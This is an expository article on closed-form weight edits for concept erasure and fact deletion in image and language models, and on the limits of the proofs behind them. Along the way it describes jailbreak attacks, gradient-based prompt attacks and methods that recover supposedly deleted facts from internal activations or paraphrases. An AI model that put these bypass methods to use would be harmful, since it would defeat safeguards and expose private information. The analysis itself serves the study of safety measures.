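# What closed-form weight edits certify about the safety of generative models

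## Weight edits, certificates and the inputs they cover

A closed-form weight edit is a change to a trained neural network that a developer computes directly from a formula, with no further training. Developers usually use it to stop certain inputs from producing an unwanted output. In image models, the main application is concept erasure. After the edit, the model should no longer draw Snoopy or imitate Van Gogh's painting style when asked. Researchers use much the same algebra on language models to rewrite or delete individual facts.

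The edited weights solve an equation, so it is often possible to prove something about them. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely allows comparable proofs, so the evidence for it is test results. The proofs for edited weights concern particular vectors at a particular layer. The open input space, meaning everything a user can give the model, also includes misspellings, other languages, invented words and, for anyone who holds the weights, vectors that correspond to no text. How far a proof about the vectors applies across this space depends on how the model turns text into vectors.

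### From a prompt to keys and values

Much of the research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three components: a text encoder, a denoising network, and a decoder that turns the network's compressed output into pixels. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The embedding depends on neighbouring words, so "ball" has a different embedding after "golf" than after "tennis". The denoising network starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using the embeddings to guide each one.

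The steering happens in the cross-attention layers. Each of these layers has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which multiply an embedding $c$ to give a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. Each position in the half-finished image supplies a third vector, the query. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write this as

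$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Roughly, keys determine where in the image a word matters and values determine what it contributes there. Text enters the layer only through $W_k$ and $W_v$, which makes those two matrices a natural place to edit. They are also small. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, put them at 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL.

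This picture fits the older models best, because their encoder computes the embeddings once and they stay fixed while the image forms. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, text and image pass through the same layers together, and the text vectors change at every layer (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*). The inputs to a matrix deep in such a model therefore depend on the emerging image as well as the prompt, and nobody can list all those vectors in advance. FLUX.2 adds another complication, because it takes its text vectors from a Mistral vision-language model that wraps each prompt in a fixed template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that 92% of the attention from image to text goes to the template's tokens rather than to the words the user typed.

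A language model also begins with tokens and embeddings. The embedding vectors pass through a stack of layers, where they are called activations, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores to probabilities and samples the next token. Fact editors usually work on one matrix in a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) follows earlier work in treating this matrix as a memory. For the phrase "The capital of France is", the incoming activation acts as a key, and the matrix outputs a value that later layers use to produce "Paris". These keys and values are different from those in cross-attention, although the arithmetic in both cases is a matrix multiplied by a vector.

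### The edit as an equation

The edit adds a change $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W_0$, giving the new matrix $W = W_0 + \Delta$. The editor lists the vectors whose outputs should change as the columns of $C$, and the outputs they should have instead as the columns of $V$. The columns of $P$ are the vectors whose outputs should stay the same. Together, $C$ and $P$ form the enumerated set, the finite list of inputs written into the equations. For erasure, $V$ usually contains the original outputs for an anchor, a harmless concept that replaces the erased one. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of redirecting "Snoopy" to "dog".

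An editor can ask the matrix to come close to the targets. This is a least-squares problem, in which $\Delta$ minimises

$$\|(W_0+\Delta)C - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts against change. *Unified Concept Editing* and its successors use this form, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still takes it as the base update. Setting the derivative to zero gives

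$$\Delta = (V - W_0C)\,C^\top\left(CC^\top + \lambda PP^\top\right)^{-1},$$

provided the matrix in brackets has an inverse. One inversion and a few multiplications finish the job. Like a regression line, though, the solution need not pass through any of the points. It generally leaves a residual, a distance between what the edited layer outputs and what the edit asked for, and Li and colleagues prove that the error on the preserved vectors has a lower bound above zero.

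The editor can instead demand an exact hit: $(W_0+\Delta)c = v$, with $\|\Delta P\|^2$ as small as that condition allows. For a single vector $c$, with $M = PP^\top$ (again assuming an inverse), the answer is

$$\Delta = (v - W_0c)\,\frac{c^\top M^{-1}}{c^\top M^{-1}c}.$$

Multiplying this by $c$ makes the fraction 1, which leaves exactly the change required. ROME, an early method for editing one fact at a time, works this way, while its successor MEMIT uses least squares. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 facts, editing a single layer one fact at a time. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), both methods made the new fact more probable than the old one every time, and the edit carried over to paraphrases in 97.25% of cases for ROME and 97.05% for MEMIT. On Llama-2 7B, the gap on paraphrases was wider, at 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT. So satisfying the equation exactly at one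 layer sometimes helps and sometimes makes no visible difference to the generated text.

Requiring listed vectors to stay unchanged is stricter than the penalty term in either formula. It means $\Delta P = 0$, so the edit must lie in a null space, the set of directions that $P$ leaves free. Li and colleagues note that the number of free directions equals the length of an embedding minus the number of independent vectors on the list. With embeddings of 768 numbers and 100 independent vectors to preserve, 668 directions remain. With 768 independent vectors, none remain, so $\Delta$ must be zero. People who edit language models reach this limit immediately if they want to protect a large body of knowledge. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) write in *BetaEdit* that the usual remedy is to treat small singular values (below 0.02, for example) as zero, which makes the null space approximate. Over 2,000 successive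 edits to a Llama 3 model, they measured a growing disturbance of the vectors that were supposed to stay unchanged, often larger than under plain MEMIT.

Even with exact arithmetic, the erasure and preservation requirements can conflict. If the erased vector is a linear combination of preserved vectors, no matrix can change its output while leaving all of theirs unchanged.

### What makes the edits attractive

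Closed-form weight edits are attractive partly because they are fast. An edit took less than a minute in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), and SPEED erases 100 concepts in five seconds. The edits need only short text descriptions of the concepts, not the image data or gradient descent used in ordinary training. The edited matrix has the same shape as the old one, so generating an image takes no longer than before. Kumar and colleagues point out that several methods that intervene during image generation do add delay. A user who runs the model locally can also switch those methods off, whereas an edit to the weights can't be switched off this way.

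Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) advertise "a one-shot solution with provable guarantees" in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. The theorems are real, and the main one concerns exact preservation of listed embeddings. It does not establish whether the model can still draw a golf ball, as a very small example shows.

### An exact equation and a nearby vector

Take a layer with two input numbers and two output numbers, and let the original matrix return every vector unchanged. Suppose that $(1, 0)$ is the embedding of "golf ball" and that the edit must send it to $(0, 1)$, the output for some anchor. This equation fixes the first column of the new matrix. It places no condition at all on the second. Both of these matrices satisfy it exactly:

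$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 1 & -9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under $A$ the first output number is always zero, so no input whatever can bring back the old output $(1, 0)$. $B$ comes from a reasonable extra request, namely to preserve "tennis ball", which sits close by at $(1, 0.1)$. It does so perfectly: $B$ sends $(1, 0.1)$ to $(1, 0.1)$. Now give $B$ the unlisted vector $(0.9, 0.1)$, only about 0.14 away from "golf ball". The output is $(10 \times 0.1,\ 0.9 - 9 \times 0.1) = (1, 0)$, exactly what the edit was supposed to remove. ($B$ also sends the anchor's own embedding to $(10, -9)$, since nobody put it on the list.)

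A theorem that the edited layer maps "golf ball" to the anchor's output holds for both $A$ and $B$, so the listed equation alone does not rule out $B$. The example can't show how often real edits resemble $B$, because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and typed text reaches only some of the vectors in that space.

### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a specified set. The familiar version for image classifiers is certified robustness, which *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) defines as a mathematical proof that a model gives reliable outputs under a certain threat model. Every certificate has four parts: the property, the set of inputs, the place in the model where the property holds, and the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, controls and can change.

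A certified property may be much weaker than it sounds. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that gives the same answer, with the same confidence, to every input. This classifier earns a certificate of robustness everywhere but is useless. In concept erasure, people want no image to show the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues state this goal as a limit on the probability of an unwanted image for any target prompt, but add that optimising it directly over a whole model is typically infeasible. They use an equation on one matrix instead, so the guarantees apply to that matrix.

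The location of an edit therefore matters, because an edit to cross-attention can stop a prompt from producing a concept while the rest of the network can still generate it. Deng and colleagues tested for this with an audit that bypasses the text. It inserts a partly formed image containing the concept at an intermediate denoising step and checks whether the network completes it. For "golf ball", erasure methods designed to resist adversarial prompts did block those prompts, but the visual features were still recoverable. This result would not contradict a correct proof about keys and values.

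Most closed-form edits come without a stated threat model, so their theorems cover an attacker who submits only the vectors on the list. A user of a hosted service can enter any text but cannot supply an embedding. Someone with a downloaded copy can search for an embedding directly or train the model further. Certificates for classifiers do specify an attacker, though Cullen and colleagues note that the usual threat model, which allows slight changes to each pixel, does not cover rotating the picture.

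### Four kinds of input set

The simplest set of inputs is a finite list. Listing the phrase "golf ball" doesn't cover the prompt "a photo of a golf ball", because the encoder gives the same words different embeddings in different sentences. A phrase of more than one token also yields several vectors, and Gandikota and colleagues align only the last token of such a concept with the last token of its replacement.

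Because matrix multiplication is linear, if $\Delta$ is zero on 100 preserved vectors, it is also zero on every weighted sum of them. There are infinitely many such sums, but they form a subspace of at most 100 dimensions within a 768-dimensional space. The theorem does not cover an embedding with any component outside that subspace. In the two-dimensional example, the equation for $(1, 0)$ determines the outputs along one line through the origin, and the troublesome vector $(0.9, 0.1)$ is just off that line.

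A region that extends in every direction around a point is the natural set for adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. A classifier's certified radius gives the size of this region. Certifying a region requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which no list of equations provides. For a single matrix, that limit is its largest stretching factor, about 1.4 for $A$ and 13.5 for $B$. A step of 0.01 away from "golf ball" therefore moves the output by at most 0.014 under $A$ but by as much as 0.135 under $B$. The corresponding calculation is far harder for a network with dozens of nonlinear layers. Prompts that mean the same thing also may not have embeddings close together, so even a large radius may leave out an ordinary paraphrase.

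The fourth option is to certify a model's behaviour over a probability distribution of prompts instead of on every input. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that there are too many possible prompts to test them all, so they draw prompts independently at random, count the good responses and compute an interval that contains the true success rate with, for example, 95% confidence. Using this method, they found that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) combines this sampling with a proved bound for each sampled prompt. From 300 prompts per task, it concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test led to a probability above 10% of outputting a leaked address.

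These sets can contain whole sentences, jailbreak attempts and long conversations, and the measurement covers the complete model instead of one layer, but failures remain possible inside the set. If 300 random prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, and a user who sends a thousand prompts from the same distribution might see ten failures. An attacker is unlikely to choose prompts at random from that distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which proves distribution-level bounds for models that grade other models' outputs, states that a change in the prompt distribution requires a new calculation on a new labelled sample.

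## Point-wise constraints on a language model's activations

A certificate must cover at least one input, and Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025) work close to that minimum in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*. They start with a list of forbidden concepts, each with an embedding, and a jailbreak prompt, which is a prompt written or found by search to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. For that prompt, they look for the smallest weight change that keeps a layer's output at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from every embedding on the list. The abstract describes a larger aim, to "make a given vocabulary set unreachable", but the equations constrain only that layer's output on the given prompt.

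### One prompt and one forbidden embedding

Treat the layer as a matrix $W$. For the jailbreak prompt it receives an activation $h$ and outputs $Wh$. Let $f$ be the forbidden embedding and $r = Wh - f$ the difference between the two. If $\|r\|$ is already $\varepsilon$ or more, the layer needs no change. Otherwise the task is to find the change $\Delta$ with the smallest $\|\Delta\|^2$ (the sum of its squared entries) for which

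$$\|r + \Delta h\| \ge \varepsilon.$$

Two inequalities settle this. By the triangle inequality, $\|r + \Delta h\|$ is at most $\|r\| + \|\Delta h\|$, so the output has to move by at least $\varepsilon - \|r\|$. And a matrix of size $\|\Delta\|$ can't move the output by more than $\|\Delta\|\,\|h\|$. Any change that works therefore has a size of at least $(\varepsilon - \|r\|)/\|h\|$. The following change has exactly that size:

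$$\Delta = (\varepsilon - \|r\|)_+ \cdot \frac{r}{\|r\|} \cdot \frac{h^\top}{\|h\|^2}.$$

The plus sign replaces a negative number with zero. The middle factor is a unit vector pointing straight away from $f$, and the last factor gives 1 when it multiplies $h$. (If the output sits exactly on $f$, then $r$ is zero and the formula breaks down, but any direction would do equally well.)

Take $h = (3, 4)$, $r = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The length of $h$ is 5 and the length of $r$ is 0.5, so the output has to move by another 0.5 in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives

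$$\Delta = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.036 & 0.048 \\ 0.048 & 0.064 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $h$ gives a push of $(0.3, 0.4)$. The new difference is $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose length is exactly 1.

This matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one and can only move the output along a single line, whatever the input. ROME's exact-hit formula also produces a rank-one matrix, and it gives this same matrix if the target is the nearest point at distance $\varepsilon$ and the identity matrix replaces $M$. The edit here has no equivalent of a preservation list, so the only protection for other inputs is that the change is small.

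### The effect on every other input

Because the formula is so simple, its effect on an unlisted activation $h'$ takes one line. When $\|r\|$ is below $\varepsilon$,

$$\Delta h' = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|^2}\,(\varepsilon - \|r\|)\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

This is the original push multiplied by the overlap $(h \cdot h')/\|h\|^2$. The activation $(4, -3)$ is orthogonal to $(3, 4)$, since $12 - 12 = 0$, and gets no push. For $(5, 0)$ the overlap is $15/25 = 0.6$, so the push shrinks to $(0.18, 0.24)$. If a reworded jailbreak produced that activation with the same starting difference of $(0.3, 0.4)$, it would end up at a distance of 0.8, short of the required 1.

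The push can also move an output toward $f$. Suppose the layer's output for $(5, 0)$ had started at $(-0.6, -0.8)$ relative to $f$, on the far side and exactly at the minimum permitted distance of 1. The same push would move it to $(-0.42, -0.56)$, only 0.7 away, so an input that satisfied the constraint before the edit would violate it afterward. Negative overlaps reverse the push, with similar results.

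If two activations have the same length, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between the last hidden states (the activations between layers) of different prompts of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 for Pythia. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) cites earlier work in which two random states from one layer often had a cosine above 0.5, and attributes this to a large component that all states in a layer share. These figures are only a rough guide to the inputs of an edited matrix inside a feed-forward block, but taken at face value, they mean that an unrelated prompt would receive about a fifth of the push in the Llama and Mistral models and about four fifths in Pythia.

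Neither figure is clearly good or bad, because the formula distinguishes a reworded attack from a question about cooking only by the angle between their activations and the original $h$. The edit leaves both ordinary questions and new jailbreaks alone when the overlap is small, and changes both when it is large.

If the edited matrix is invertible, the layer can still produce exactly $f$ when its input is the vector $h^*$ that solves $(W + \Delta)h^* = f$. A matrix with more inputs than outputs usually has many such vectors. However, there may be no text prompt that gives the layer any such vector as input.

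### Several forbidden embeddings

When several embeddings are forbidden, the output has to stay outside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each one. The region outside a ball is not convex, because a straight line between two permitted points on opposite sides passes through the ball. With one ball, the triangle inequality still identifies the best solution, but that argument no longer works with several.

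Rezkellah and Dakhmouche write down the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a minimum under inequality constraints. Roughly, a point passes if making the change any smaller would, to first order, violate a constraint that is only just satisfied. Every point that passes is a best solution if the problem is convex; otherwise the best solution still passes, given some regularity conditions, but other points may too.

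A layer with a single output shows the difference. Let its input be 1, its current output 0 and $\varepsilon = 1$, with forbidden values at $-0.5$ and $0.8$, which together rule out everything between $-1.5$ and $1.8$. Both endpoints pass the KKT test, since any small step back towards 0 enters the forbidden zone. But the squared change is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ for a move to $-1.5$ and $1.8^2 = 3.24$ for a move to $1.8$.

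In Appendix C, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche use a loop instead of solving the conditions for the whole list together. Each round, they find the forbidden embedding closest to the current output, use the single-embedding formula to compute a weight change for it, and add a fraction $\alpha$ of that change to the weights. The loop stops when no forbidden embedding is closer than $\varepsilon$ to the output, or after a set number of rounds. They call the result "semi-closed-form", which is fair, but they don't prove that the loop finds the smallest change or that the change it finds meets all the conditions.

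In the one-number example, the loop finds neither. The closest forbidden value to 0 is $-0.5$, so a full step pushes the output up to 0.5. That is only 0.3 from the other forbidden value, so the next step pushes it down to $-0.2$. The output then alternates between 0.5 and $-0.2$ for as long as the loop runs. Smaller steps shorten the swing but don't end it. A real layer has thousands of output numbers, so there is usually some room to move away from the forbidden outputs in another direction. The example therefore doesn't show that the loop often gets stuck, but it is a reason to check the final distances.

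Damping can leave the distance slightly short of $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ is one half and there is a single forbidden embedding, each round closes half of the remaining gap. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, the distance after ten rounds is about 0.9995. The shortfall hardly matters in practice, but only the undamped formula guarantees a distance of at least $\varepsilon$. Checking the inequality on the finished weights would restore the guarantee for that prompt.

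### From a distance at one layer to a word

Even a perfect solution constrains only one activation at one layer. The calculation assumes $h$ is fixed, but an edit to an earlier layer can change $h$ and invalidate the solution for a later layer, unless the developer recomputes the solutions in layer order. Each token of the answer also produces new activations that the constraint for the original prompt doesn't cover. In most language models, each feed-forward block adds its output to a running vector that bypasses the block, so information about a forbidden concept can reach later layers without passing through the edited matrix.

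Distance is also an unreliable proxy for a word's probability. At the last layer, language models commonly score a word by the inner product of the output vector and the word's own vector. Suppose the word's vector is $f = (1, 0)$ and the current output is $(1.5, 0)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the edit moves the output to $(2, 0)$. This increases the distance from $f$ from 0.5 to 1, as required, but it also raises the word's score from 1.5 to 2. Some provable-repair methods avoid this problem by constraining the margins between output scores directly. Only experiments can establish whether the point-wise edit stops the model from producing the forbidden words.

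### The experiments

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche tested three small open-weight models on two sets of prompts. One came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. The other was their own "obedience" set, built on 100 forbidden words, including "sword", "penalty" and "justice". They compared the edit with SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt, and with Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction reminding the model to behave responsibly. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

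| Model and test set | No defence | Point-wise edit | SmoothLLM | Self-Reminder, three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, HarmBench | 11.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Mistral 7B, HarmBench | 30.0 | 5.88 | 18.9 | 19.8–28.5 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 22.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 12.8–19.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, own set | 60.5 | 5.49 | 30.2 | 2.0–18.0 |
| Mistral 7B, own set | 90.0 | 36.5 | 61.0 | 66.0–95.0 |
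| Gemma 2B, own set | 85.3 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 58.0–89.0 |

The edit has the lowest rate in five of the six rows. On the obedience set with Llama, two of the three reminders did better than the edit, with almost no computation. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche also tried two formulations that need gradient search. One makes refusal phrases more likely, and the other makes harmful replies less likely under the worst prompt the search can find. They report that both barely improved on no defence, but their tables don't include the figures. They also don't state how many prompts each percentage is based on, so a rate of 5.88% could be 1 success in 17 or 12 in 204.

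The definition of success matters more. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche count an attack as successful only if the model generates the exact forbidden word or sentence, so a synonym, a misspelling or a full answer in different words would count as a successful defence. That is a generous way to score an edit aimed at the embeddings of forbidden concepts, and it differs from HarmBench's usual method. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to judge whether an answer carries out the request or clearly tries to (copyright requests get a separate text-matching test). By that standard, Mistral 7B complied with about 46% of plain requests with no attack, and with 69.8% under GCG, a strong automated attack. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche's figure for undefended Mistral under attack is 30.0%, so their numbers are evidently on a different scale. Mazeika and colleagues also found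 that when success depends on matching strings, changing the length of the generated answer can shift the success rate by up to 30%.

The refusal figures show the same gap. After the edit, Llama refused outright in 100% of cases and Gemma in 97.4%, but Mistral in only 26.7%. If that last figure covers the same answers as the 5.88%, about two thirds of Mistral's answers neither contained the exact target nor refused. Those answers may have been harmless, garbled, or compliant in different words. A model that refused every question would also score 100%, and the tables include no results on ordinary questions that could rule this out for Llama.

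Rezkellah and Dakhmouche measured unlearning by perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For forbidden words from the obedience set, perplexity rose from 6.48 to 7.74 in Llama and from 8.63 to 13.74 in Mistral, the largest of the six increases they report. The average probability per token therefore fell from about 15% to 13% in Llama and from about 12% to 7% in Mistral. The words became somewhat less likely, but the models could still easily produce them. Without perplexities for ordinary words, it is hard to tell whether the edit affected the forbidden ones in particular.

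### Which prompts the edit had already seen

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche used the attack from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024), which needs access to the model's weights. The attacker represents part of the prompt as a continuous blend of possible tokens, follows the gradient towards blends that make a chosen reply more probable, and converts the result back to real tokens. This is a serious attack, at least against an unedited model. On Vicuna 7B, with 60 seconds per prompt, it succeeded 87% of the time, as judged by pattern matching, compared with 83% for GCG.

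Rezkellah and Dakhmouche never say outright that they computed a new edit for every test prompt, but their formula and timings both suggest it. The formula uses $h$, the activation that the jailbreak prompt produces, so the prompt has to exist before anyone can compute the edit. They report average times "per test case" of 38.89 seconds for the attack and 20.16 seconds for the edit on Llama, and 27.43 and 17.28 seconds on Mistral. If each prompt did get its own edit, the success rates mostly measure whether an edit built for a known attack stops that same attack. They would be weak evidence about new prompts, and a deployed system would have to recognise each attack first or else edit the model for every message. The paper describes no second search for attacks on the edited weights, which somebody holding those weights would try.

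An edit computed once and then tested on new prompts gives better evidence about unlisted inputs. In *DELMAN*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) built one from 200 HarmBench requests. They used GPT-4 to pick out the harmful word or phrase in each request, averaged its activations over five sentences to get a key, and ran a short gradient search for an output that leads to a fixed refusal. They then used MEMIT's least-squares formula to write all the key-output pairs into two layers. They tested the edited models against three kinds of attack, on HarmBench and on three other datasets not used in the edit, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. The average attack success rate fell from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna-7B and from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, Vicuna's score rose from 6.77 to 6.84 and Llama's fell from 6.89 to 6.31.

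No theorem covers those other datasets. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful words from different categories and datasets produce overlapping keys, so an edit for some of them also acts on the rest. This is another case of the partial push, although in a least-squares edit the overlap also depends on the other listed keys and on the model's typical activations. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the groups of keys largely coincide. Groups that are far apart in thousands of dimensions can coincide in such a plot, so measuring the overlaps in the full space would be a stronger test.

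## Deleting facts from language models

ROME changes one fact in a language model by editing one matrix so that it returns a chosen output for one input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built it to find out where models store facts, and their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, warns that it is not a practical method for large-scale use. But other researchers tried using it to delete facts. If an edit can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, the same kind of edit with a meaningless replacement might remove somebody's home address.

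### One key and one value

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements it could complete correctly, then repeated each run with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one activation from the noise-free run, at the last token of the name in a middle layer, recovered nearly half of the lost probability. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward matrix $W$ in a middle layer. Its key $k_*$ represents the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "Space Needle".

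That vector also depends on the words before the name. Meng and colleagues average it over about 50 short random texts that end with the name, so $k_*$ is a typical key for the subject but probably doesn't exactly match the key of any real prompt.

The new value $v_*$ comes from gradient descent. The search looks for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the matrix's normal output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Nothing guarantees that this search finds a good vector, and only the step after it is closed-form:

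$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This is the exact-hit formula again, so $\hat W$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. Instead of a preservation list, Meng and colleagues use keys sampled from Wikipedia text. These keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, and $C = KK^\top$.

For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k' = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

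As in the point-wise edit, every key gets some fraction of the same push, but $C^{-1}$ now weights the overlap with $k_*$. Suppose ordinary keys are large along the first coordinate, with $C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. The key $(1, 0)$ then gets a tenth of the push and $(0, 1)$ gets nine tenths, whereas the unweighted formula would give each of them half. The weighting concentrates the change in directions that keys from ordinary text seldom take, which should reduce the overlap caused by the large component that all activations in a layer share.

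The same subject in a new context might produce a key with a fraction of 0.6. If the original matrix gave the same value for both keys, the edited output would be 60% $v_*$ and 40% the old value. Whether the model then outputs Paris or Seattle depends on the later layers.

The replacement usually works. Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert, and tested 2,000 of them on GPT-J. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit.

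Those scores compare two probabilities, so an edit can succeed while the old answer remains quite likely. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. This is a bigger problem for deleting a fact than for correcting one, because the reverse prompt can still reveal the fact.

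### Many facts at once

A later edit can break an earlier one because it also shifts the model's output for the first fact's key, by a fraction of the shift it makes for the second fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured this damage on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%.

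MEMIT uses least squares to fit all the new facts together, though it still finds each target by gradient descent. It also spreads the change over several layers, starting with the lowest and recomputing the activations after each one. With the same 10,000 facts, MEMIT reached 96.7% on the edited prompts, 89.7% on paraphrases, and 26.6% on unrelated facts. The gap between MEMIT and ROME is smaller when facts are inserted one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT inserted each new fact slightly less reliably than ROME but forgot just over a third as many of the earlier ones.

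*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the update to a null space to protect other knowledge. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and multiplies the update by a projector $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$, so in theory every key in $K_0$ keeps its old output. The protection is approximate in practice because the method applies the usual cut-off, here treating eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ below 0.01 as zero.

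*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 99.25% of the edits had succeeded. The score on neighbouring facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, which doesn't contradict the theorem, since those facts need not be in $K_0$. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such declines to the fixed projector, which isn't updated as new facts are inserted. Its version removes the directions of each new batch from the free space. This protects all earlier keys exactly if every nonzero singular value is kept, and approximately with the cut-off used in practice.

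All this concerns what an edit preserves. A perfect projector would show that an edit about Seattle leaves the model's stored facts about Chicago intact, but not whether anyone can still extract "Seattle" from the model.

### Deletion as absence from a list of guesses

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, addressed that question directly. In their definition, an attacker uses the model to produce a set of $B$ candidate answers, and a fact counts as deleted only if the true answer is not among them. For $N$ facts with answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $S_i$, the attack success rate is

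$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in S_i], \qquad |S_i| = B,$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. Allowing several guesses makes sense for privacy. Someone breaking into an account often gets more than one try at a password, and someone bent on harassment can write to ten possible email addresses. A person who asked for the deletion of a work address would hardly be satisfied to find it in a list of ten.

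Patil and colleagues took CounterFact questions that GPT-J could answer and used ROME to replace each answer with the word "dummy". The edits achieved 99.6% of the possible change in the new answer's probability, the usual measure of success. But an attacker with access to the model's internals still recovered 38% of the original answers with $B = 20$. The attack converts the activations between layers into word scores and collects words that score highly or whose scores rise sharply from one layer to the next. ROME edited layer 6, but the attack worked best on much later layers, mostly 16 to 23, where the old answer's score often rose and then fell away before the final output.

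An attacker without internal access, who could only reword the question and sample answers, recovered 29% of the deleted facts. This is consistent with ROME's 99.1% on paraphrases because the two figures measure different things. If the old answer had kept a probability of 1.7% for every fact, 20 independent samples would include it 29% of the time.

The figures for $B = 20$ should be discounted because some successes could be lucky guesses, which the definition doesn't distinguish from answers recovered from the edited model. For each relation, such as "is a citizen of", CounterFact has about 60 different answers, so 20 random guesses from the right list would succeed about a third of the time if the answers were equally common. The internal attack's 18% success rate with a single candidate is better evidence that traces of the particular facts remained, since one random guess from the same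 list would succeed less than 2% of the time. MEMIT did worse than ROME with the same replacement word, with an internal attack recovering 89% of the answers on another set of questions, zsRE.

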